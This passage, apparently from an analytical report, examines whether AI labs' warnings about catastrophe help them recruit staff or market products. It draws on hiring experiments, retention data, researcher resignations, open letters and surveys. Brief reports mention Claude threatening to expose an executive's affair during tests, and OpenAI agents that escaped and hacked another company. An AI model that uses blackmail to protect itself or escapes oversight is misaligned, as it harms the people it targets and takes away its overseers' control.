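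AI researchers are highly educated, so this pattern favours the claim that purpose helps to recruit them. But the effect depended on the cause. Environmental statements and B Corp certificates, which recognise companies' social and environmental conduct, had a clear effect, while statements about diversity or bribery had no detectable effect. If the appeal varies this much between familiar causes, a warning about human extinction could be much more or less effective than any of them.

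The two studies also point to different reasons for the appeal. Among the Mechanical Turk workers who had read a charity message, those who took it as a sign that the employer would treat its staff well asked for less money, while feeling good about the charity made little difference. In Brazil, 92 percent of the 672 classifiable written answers mentioned shared values instead of personal advantage. An engineer might join a lab that warns about AI for either reason, because they share its fear or because they think a company that admits to frightening facts about its product will also be honest with its employees. The lab would end up with an unusually worried workforce only if engineers joined because they shared its fear.

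### When purpose backfires

A social purpose can make employees behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24 percent more of them shirked when the employer advertised its good works. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, the researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk part of their wage in advance to transcribe images, so workers could easily take the money and do nothing, or report readable images as unreadable. Some workers learned that the company would donate to a UNICEF education programme. Cheating was most common when the company presented the donation as made on the workers' behalf, with 30 percent more cheaters than in the comparison group.

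In an earlier working paper version of the study, which had more than 3,000 workers, List and Momeni reported a 20 percent increase in shirking, so the size of the effect changed somewhat before publication. They attribute the increase to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to allow themselves something bad.

Burbano and Chiles (2018) found evidence in the other direction. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, full-time American workers said they would be less inclined to lie to a socially responsible employer, apparently because they would feel more obliged to behave well. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what List and Momeni's workers did with money already in hand. But full-time employees have a longer relationship with their employer than people hired for an hour's transcription, and may care more about betraying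 it.

A purpose can also motivate workers less if it looks like a tactic. Chicago Booth reports an experiment by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier in which about 3,000 temporary workers wrote advertising slogans for a pharmaceutical distributor. When there was no donation to charity, 61 percent completed an optional extra round, compared with 52 percent when there was one. The share fell further when the donation depended on the extra work. Workers also thought better of a company that just gave money than of one that gave after market research had shown that giving would be profitable. If researchers react the same way, the public argument over whether AI warnings are marketing could make those warnings less useful for recruitment, whichever side is right.

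### From gig work to AI research

Most of these experiments involved short, badly paid jobs. List acknowledged to Mic, a news site, that remote online workers looking for extra cash may differ from full-time staff at a socially responsible firm. The average worker in Burbano's Mechanical Turk experiment gave up less than 2 cents, which is weak evidence of whether a machine-learning researcher would give up $50,000. The Brazilian estimate of 10 percent comes from people with a median wage of 2,750 reais a month, and they lost nothing by rating an invented posting.

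Researchers also face a different choice. A gig worker knows only a few sentences about an employer, while a researcher with an offer from a frontier lab can read its publications and question friends who work there, and may have watched it for years. The experiments compared an employer that stated a purpose with one that didn't. A researcher choosing between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is comparing employers whose leaders all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so it matters for recruitment whether one of them seems more sincere than the others.

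A warning could also put off more applicants than a charity donation would. Hardly anyone would refuse a job because the company helps schoolchildren, but someone told that a company's product may kill everyone could reasonably decide not to help build it. Others may find the claim absurd and prefer a lab that doesn't make it. The average effect on applications could therefore be zero or negative, even if the warning strongly attracted a worried minority.

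Some evidence suggests that the effect could be larger on researchers than on gig workers. It was strongest among graduates in Brazil and among the best-rated workers on Mechanical Turk, and people with high salaries can more easily afford to give up some pay. The experiments make it plausible that a purpose attracts skilled workers, but they provide no usable estimate of how much a lab saves in wages by warning about AI.

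### What warnings do to an audience

Critics who speak of criti-hype expect frightening claims to make AI seem more powerful. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this, though it mainly examines whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and surveyed them before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Four groups read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without phrases such as "how they think". The human-sounding wording made little or no difference.

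A separate group of 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, which differed from the other packets in substance as well as wording. It contained excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper report on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's description of tests in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

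After reading these articles, people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The factor was about 147,000 for opinions of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing, and the researchers count anything above 10 as strong. They tested only how this group's answers changed after reading, but the four neutral groups answered the same questions, so their average changes provide a rough comparison.

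| Change after reading | Articles on danger | Neutral articles (range of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society (five-point scale) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| AI will replace human workers (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 |

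Comparing the groups matters most for loss of control, where agreement fell in every group because the later survey used more extreme statements, such as that humans might be unable to switch advanced AI off. Agreement fell least among people who had read the articles about danger, so those articles may have raised their concern even though the before-and-after test was inconclusive.

The last row gives the closest evidence on perceived capability. It combines six questions, including whether AI will equal human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years and whether respondents would prefer it. The articles on danger did not change the combined score, and the Bayes factor favoured no change. On one of the six questions, more people said AI would put human experts out of work, as critics would expect, but Hou and colleagues classed that result as inconclusive. People may also think a system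 is powerful and still want a human doctor, so these questions don't measure exactly what an investor or customer would want to know.

This is limited evidence against the view that warnings are good advertising. The articles lowered readers' opinion of AI and did not clearly raise their expectations of what it would do. An AI company might still benefit if readers blamed the technology in general and admired the firm for being frank about it. But Hou and colleagues didn't ask about trust in Anthropic, and because the three articles came in one packet, we can't tell which of them changed readers' minds.

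Warnings could also benefit companies by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, as Calo feared. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. In every case, people were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. This counts against the idea that people who worry more about one risk must worry less about another, but Calo was writing about what governments do. Legislatures have limited time and money, so they could still neglect one subject for the other even if voters care about both.

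AI experts seem harder to persuade than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each a short reading. Three of the readings were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The comparison group read a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention extinction or human-level AI. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including that people generally overstate catastrophic risks.

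Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario had about as little effect as the WIRED article. Only 87 experts got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The experts found Russell's sober excerpt the most convincing. One participant dismissed their reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". If that reaction is common, being sensational does little to earn a scientist the respect of other scientists.

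Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report larger changes after a talk at Harvard, but had no comparison group. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments with him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

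The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Answers changed most among people new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher figure afterward and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten who called themselves experts gave a lower figure, and the rest didn't change theirs. The share who agreed that preventing extinction should be a global priority was already 93 percent before the talk and rose to 96 percent.

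These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they were already far more worried than a typical audience would be. Some may also have felt they were expected to give a higher number after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, so he had an interest in finding that the talk was persuasive. The survey had no similar group that heard a different talk, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the occasion or of answering the same questions twice.

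### What an audience thinks of the speaker

A speaker's reputation with an audience can rise or fall whether or not the speaker persuades them. Kestin and Soares didn't ask what the audience thought of Soares, and the other AI experiments didn't measure opinions of the person or company giving the warning. The best evidence on reputation comes from older research on other subjects.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Depending on the version, he reported a finding, discussed the dangers, or urged action. His credibility dropped only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, and stayed about the same in the other versions, including one in which he called for action on climate change in general. A general warning may therefore do little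 harm to an AI scientist's credibility with the public, while support for a particular policy could do more if listeners dislike or don't expect that policy. Because the scientist was fictional, the experiment could not measure any penalty at work.

Warning may even make a speaker look clever. In *Brilliant but Cruel*, Amabile (1983) found that people who read excerpts from book reviews judged the unfavourable reviewers to be more intelligent and expert than the favourable ones, but less likeable. This supports the suspicion about pessimists that Bristow and colleagues mention, though it applies better to an academic who criticises the industry than to an executive. The reviewers were criticising other people's books, whereas Amodei and Altman are warning about technology that their own companies make, and an audience might find that honest, reckless or self-serving.

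### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have taken an AI company's warning about catastrophe, shown it to some people at random, and measured whether they became more willing to apply for a job, trust the company, believe in its technology or invest in it. The methods already exist. An experimenter could write four descriptions of the same company, equal in length:

- one that covers only its products and working conditions;
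- one that adds a hopeful purpose, such as curing diseases;
- one that adds a warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction;
- one that gives the same warning and adds that the company is working to prevent it.

Comparing the last two versions would separate the effect of fear from the effect of posing as a saviour, which Ng considers part of the pitch. The hopeful version would show whether a warning attracts people who wouldn't be drawn to an ordinary good cause.

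Participants should include qualified machine-learning researchers, who should state their p(doom) several weeks before reading the descriptions so that the descriptions can't influence it. Burbano's method could measure the lowest salary they would accept, provided that real offers followed. If the warning lowered that salary only among people who were already worried, the result would support the idea of a mission discount. To test the criti-hype claim, separate groups of customers and investors could rate how capable the company's models are and divide real money between its shares and a broad market fund. If the claim is right, the warning should raise both the ratings and the investment in the company.

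Finding enough researchers would be difficult. The experiment would need about 550 people for each description, or 2,200 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in applications from 30 to 38 percent. That is roughly the increase the charitable letter produced at $11 an hour. The Brazilian design needs fewer people because each person rates many postings. It would work with a few hundred researchers if a recruiter agreed to match them with real vacancies afterward.

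Most candidates already know what Anthropic and OpenAI say about extinction, so they would have the warning in mind even if their letter left it out, and the experiment would underestimate its effect. Using an unknown start-up would avoid this problem, but candidates might take its warning less seriously than one from a company they believe could build the dangerous system.

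## Hiring, retention and resignations at AI companies

People who change jobs show which employer they prefer, and sometimes how much money they will give up to work there. If warnings about catastrophe help a company recruit, the effect should be easiest to see at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded frontier lab. Some people have resigned from labs to warn the public, and much of what they lost and gained is on record.

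### Who stays and who moves

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. Of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80 percent were still there after two years. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. The table also includes a second measure from SignalFire's research, which the news site OODA Loop reported later in 2025.

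| | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

SignalFire took the retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people sometimes neglect to update. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their profiles, so a count based on LinkedIn would have missed both departures. Meta's AI division has no LinkedIn page, so its 64 percent retention rate covers the whole company, including employees who don't work on AI.

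Some news reports also described the 80 percent figure imprecisely. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) applied it to employees "hired over the last two years", which would include people who had started the month before. SignalFire manages about $3 billion, invests in AI companies and uses the same career-tracking software to help them hire, so it has a reason to publish striking numbers, though no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

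Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in retention is only two percentage points. If Anthropic had hired 200 people in the period, for example, chance alone could move its figure by five or six points in either direction. DeepMind could also keep people through noncompete clauses. Nolan reports that it was enforcing clauses that barred some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, on full salary.

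The ratios for moves between labs look much more impressive, but SignalFire gives no counts, so eight to one could mean 80 engineers against 10 or 8 against 1. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for company size. If OpenAI had 1,500 engineers and Anthropic had 500, and 2 percent of each group moved to the other lab, 30 would go to Anthropic and 10 to OpenAI. That is a ratio of three to one, even though both groups were equally likely to move. Size is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance, but it could explain part of it.

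SignalFire did not repeat the comparison in its next annual report. SignalFire (2026) groups six AI labs together and finds that they increasingly resemble large technology companies, with similar sales, marketing and design departments. It also reports that about 9 percent of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year. At that rate, 83 percent would remain after two years, slightly more than Anthropic's 80 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because long-serving engineers tend to leave less often than recent recruits and a weak job market discourages everyone from leaving. Still, Anthropic's rate isn't high enough to need a special explanation. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the best companies at keeping engineers, and most of them rarely mention extinction.

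### Why engineers might choose Anthropic

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to a culture of autonomy for researchers, flexible working, careers that don't require people to become managers, and the popularity of Claude models with the developers Anthropic wants to hire. It does not list safety as a reason. Nolan mentions the same attractions but adds that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have drawn some leading engineers.

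Money is another obvious explanation. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic was valued at $170 billion in the summer of 2025. A year later, it was aiming to go public at $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). If it reached that value without having issued new shares, an employee's stake would have grown almost twelvefold in value. Engineers who chose Anthropic in 2023 or 2024 couldn't have known this, but they could see that a small, fast-growing company had more room to rise than Google.

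Stock can't explain the whole pattern, because OpenAI's employees were also becoming rich, yet OpenAI kept a smaller share of its recruits than Anthropic did. Quartz reports that OpenAI paid an average of $1.5 million per employee in stock in 2025, and Nolan writes that some of its top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. SignalFire did not record what engineers earned before and after they moved, so we can't tell from its figures whether any of them accepted lower pay for the sake of a company's mission.

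Selection probably also contributed to Anthropic's retention. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safeguards. The employees counted in SignalFire's retention figure joined by early 2023, when Anthropic had little to offer besides its founders' concern about safety. Recruits who shared that concern would have had few comparable employers to move to.

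Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is the best-known case. Leike helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power. On leaving, he complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) summarises his other complaints, including that OpenAI had starved the team of resources and broken its promise about computing power. Leike was working at Anthropic within weeks of leaving.

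Leike's case supports the idea that safety helps Anthropic recruit, but it is little evidence that warnings do. Altman and Amodei had both signed the statement on extinction a year earlier, so Leike left one company whose leader had warned about catastrophe for another. By his own account, he left because of how OpenAI had treated his team. A lab that spent heavily on safety research without mentioning extinction might have attracted him just as well.

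In 2025 Meta made very large offers to staff at several AI labs. Jackson reports that Amodei said on a podcast that several Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He refused to match the offers, citing fairness, and said Meta was trying to buy something money couldn't buy, "alignment with the mission". This account comes from a chief executive who was recruiting at the time, and an employee who expected Anthropic's shares to rise could have refused Meta for purely financial reasons.

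Altman made a similar boast, saying that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. But Newser reports that Meta hired more than 20 of OpenAI's staff, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT and became Meta's chief scientist for AI. OpenAI responded with bonuses worth millions of dollars for some employees. These hires and bonuses are a good reason to treat both executives' claims with caution.

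Anthropic's leaders seem unsure how many people join for the mission. Fore describes reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, and that Amodei worries about how the money affects the company's ability to keep committed staff. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would not be happy. Answers to this question are weak evidence of commitment, since a candidate who cares only about money can give the answer Anthropic wants. Some applicants reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching for these interviews.

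### What computer science students say they want

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. The results suggest that most put pay well ahead of ethics. Respondents ranked six named considerations and could add one of their own. A lower number in the table means a higher priority.

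| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

About two thirds of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. If respondents had applied to a company involved in something that worried them, Abdalla and colleagues showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked whether they would reconsider. Of these respondents, 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply. Several said they badly needed work, and one would accept "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

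This counts against the idea that a purpose can easily attract the average programmer, but it is weaker evidence about frontier labs. The survey covered military work, exploitative working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not AI catastrophe. Its respondents were also looking for a first job in a bad market, while an experienced AI researcher may have several generous offers and can choose between them on grounds other than pay. A minority could also care strongly about purpose without changing the average rank much. Anthropic has a few thousand employees, so it could fill most of its jobs with engineers worried about AI even if they were rare in the profession.

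Respondents also underestimated one another's concern. For example, 22 percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1 percent thought that most of their field felt this way. People who wrongly believe they are alone have a reason to stay quiet, as Kuran's theory of preference falsification predicts.

### Promises that weakened

Some critics argue that labs attract idealistic staff with promises about safety and then break those promises. The State of AI, a small news site, writes that existential risk has been an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic to discuss because naming the danger is part of its brand. It notes that Jacob Coxon, who later resigned, joined because of Anthropic's reputation for being open about the danger. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors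 were moving ahead.

The main promise at issue is Anthropic's pledge, in the safety policy it first published in 2023, to pause training if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a narrower commitment that depends partly on what its competitors are doing. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, answered critics by saying that stopping alone while others raced ahead would help nobody.

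Kaplan may be right about the effect on safety, but his reply doesn't fully answer the complaint about recruitment. Someone who took a lower salary in 2023 because Anthropic had promised to pause didn't get what they had accepted the lower salary for, even if the company had good reasons to change its mind. The old promise was also better evidence of sincerity, since keeping it could have lost Anthropic its position in the industry. If the promise had been an important reason for people to join, one would expect worried staff to leave more often after February 2026, but SignalFire hasn't published the figures that could show this.

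OpenAI is an earlier example. It fell short on the computing power it had promised Leike's team, and it also disappointed Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022 to work on how society should govern AI. He said he joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as its systems became more powerful, and quit because he gradually lost trust in its leaders. Talk of safety can attract people who later become a company's best-informed critics, which makes it a riskier recruiting tool than a donation to charity.

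### Pay for safety work outside the labs

People who warn about AI can also earn a living at nonprofits and universities, mostly from grants. The field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), distributes part of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. In early 2025 it said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over the next five months. That is a lot of money for an academic field, but it would have covered average 2025 stock awards for about 27 OpenAI employees.

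Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for some senior software engineers in 2026, according to Fore. A nonprofit that matched those salaries still couldn't offer shares, which may be the larger part of a lab employee's income. An engineer who could work at either therefore usually gives up money by choosing the nonprofit, so donors' money is a poor explanation for that engineer's worry about AI.

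The comparison is different for philosophers, writers and campaigners whom no lab would hire as engineers. Their alternative may be an insecure academic post or freelance work, so a grant to study extinction could be the best-paid work available to them. Donors who take the danger seriously could therefore increase the number of people who write about it, even if all those writers are sincere. The money also gives grant holders a reason to keep quiet if they stop worrying.

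Executives are a separate case. Fore puts Amodei's fortune at $15.5 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would leave him about $3 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman owned no equity in OpenAI as of February 2026 and received a salary of $76,001 in 2024. Other investments have made him a billionaire too. If warnings lower OpenAI's wage costs, Altman doesn't gain as a shareholder, but he may still benefit from running a more powerful company.

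### What Hinton and Kokotajlo gave up

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is probably the most famous resignation over AI risk, but he gave up less by leaving than most researchers would have. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Ten years earlier, Google had paid $44 million for the small company he founded with two students, so he was unlikely to need the salary. He also said Google had acted responsibly, which avoided a quarrel with the company.

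In return, Hinton gained the freedom to speak and became the best-known scientist warning about AI. His 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics was for his early work on neural networks, so it doesn't count as a gain from warning, though it gave his warnings a larger audience. His departure is weaker evidence of sincerity because he was 75, and a scientist of that age might well have retired even if he weren't worried. The risk to his reputation was more serious, because he was saying publicly that his life's work could turn out to be a disaster.

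When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company's exit agreement forbade former employees ever to criticise it, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Time values his shares at about $2 million, and he estimated that they made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

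After Vox published its report in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their shares, whether or not they had signed, or enforce the ban on criticism. It appears that Kokotajlo was prepared to lose $2 million and then didn't have to, though people often say that he gave it up.

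His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity. He made the decision before OpenAI retreated, when he had good reason to think he would lose the shares, and few people would risk most of their family's savings for a belief they didn't hold. But it doesn't show how sincere his former colleagues were. Those who signed may have been just as worried but less able to afford to refuse.

Former employees who keep their OpenAI shares may still be unable to sell them, because the company is private and decides when current and former employees may sell. In 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would give up any power to exclude critics from these sales. OpenAI replied only that it had never cancelled vested equity. Fortune (2026) describes a former researcher named Ho who had just founded a company and was still "stressing" about locked-up OpenAI shares that made up a "huge proportion" of his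 net worth. Someone in his position has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even without a written ban on criticism.

The larger cost to Kokotajlo was probably the pay he gave up by leaving. OpenAI's average stock compensation for 2025 alone was worth three quarters of everything he had risked. But he gained a good deal of attention. *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and colleagues at his new nonprofit published in 2025, drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks. One member of an online forum had suggested raising money to replace part of his lost shares. These rewards were hard to predict when he resigned, and they were worth most to someone who wanted to spend the next few years warning about AI.

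Coxon's case is similar on a smaller scale. He left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares there had vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios also reports that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their stock. Leike lost even less in career terms, because a competing lab wanted the work he thought OpenAI had neglected.

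### The 2024 letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that losing control of AI could result in human extinction and wrote that companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked the companies to stop banning criticism related to risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

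Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at a frontier lab. The four at OpenAI all withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed openly. Six of the eight former employees gave their names. One would expect this pattern if people mainly feared punishment by a current employer, though thirteen people are too few to prove it.

The signers wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation because of past cases in the industry, but the letter doesn't document any punishment of them. Nanda still worked at Google two years later. Daniel Ziegler, who signed as a former OpenAI employee, was at Anthropic by 2026, so criticising the industry hadn't prevented him from working in it. Less is known about the anonymous signers, who are most likely to have had something to lose.

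Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific allegation to the press, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggests that confidentiality agreements may explain why the charges had so little detail. If so, the agreements withheld details that outsiders could have checked and left the public with general expressions of alarm, which are easy to dismiss.

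### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, far more employees signed a much milder letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped. The signers wrote that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development.

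SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) quoted a total of 1,324 signers by 2 August. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved (2026) shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta on the first day. Nanda, Leike, Coxon and Hubinger all signed. So did Pobar, one of the engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta. If he moved for money, his signature suggests that people who do so may still be worried.

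Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's workforce had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. The estimate uses workforce sizes from LinkedIn, which lists 5,567 employees at Anthropic. A month later, Fore put the number at "more than 2,500", which would raise Anthropic's share to as much as 22 percent. Anthropic is well ahead on either figure, as one would expect if worried people choose to work there. But Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and its chief executive signed it, so its staff had less to fear from signing and may have felt more pressure to do so.

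For employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, the letter was close to company policy. OpenAI also gave its official support, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told a podcast "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". An OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with several of the most senior people in the company. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped gather signatures, and the large number of names also protected each signer.

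The letter's mild wording makes it harder to know what the signers believed. It mentions losing control of AI systems but not extinction. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks the organisers left the danger vague on purpose so that more people could sign. Soares called this "softpedaling". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that signers' comments differed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, and signed because a plan seemed better than a panic. The 1,324 signers therefore can't all be counted as having stated a concern about catastrophe.

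Some signers went much further under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently need a slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the earlier letter did so anonymously. This suggests that strong warnings had become less risky for OpenAI employees, at least in the weeks after the company's agents had hacked another company and while its leaders were expressing similar worries.

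The large majority of employees did not sign, but it is hard to know why. The letter was only one day old when Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Many employees may not have heard of it in time, or may have disagreed with asking the US government for help. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously absent. Its staff may have been less worried or had more to lose, or the organisers may have had few contacts there.

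Of those who signed on the first day, 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or attention from reporters, but others presumably worried about managers or future employers, even though so many executives had signed. Signing also didn't require anyone to criticise their own company, the kind of criticism OpenAI's exit agreements had tried to prevent.

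## Surveys of what AI researchers believe

Open letters show only the views of people who chose to sign, and many of their colleagues stay silent for unknown reasons. A confidential survey can put the same question to both groups. This makes it possible to test whether concern is weaker among researchers who can't gain from expressing it, and weaker in confidential answers than in public statements, as the incentive explanation predicts.

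### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey. The team emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and received 2,778 responses. Those who reached the part about human extinction each answered one of three questions, picked at random. Respondents also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming somebody eventually builds machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

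| Question (2023) | Median answer | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| AI's overall effect is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 38% |

On three of the four wordings, the typical researcher put the danger at about 5 percent. The mean for the first question was higher, at 16.2 percent according to Kestin and Soares, because a minority gave very large numbers.

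The median in the second row, for extinction caused by losing control of AI, is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could explain the four-point difference between the shares giving at least 10 percent. Because people prefer round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

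AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers still saw serious danger and expected powerful AI earlier than before. The comparisons below come from the 2023 survey, which had more respondents.

In these surveys, researchers' concern did not rise along with the rewards for warning about AI. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, when OpenAI had only just started, and was still 5 percent in 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction brought warnings far more attention, but the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent. The share of researchers who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent.

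If attention makes people more alarmist, as Ng argues, the surveys should have shown a rise rather than a fall. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023, up from two, but authors from the original two answered much like the rest, so the wider invitation probably doesn't explain the fall. Few respondents had received any public attention themselves, however, so the fall is much weaker evidence about the handful of researchers whom reporters regularly call than about the profession as a whole.

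### Academics, industry and outsiders

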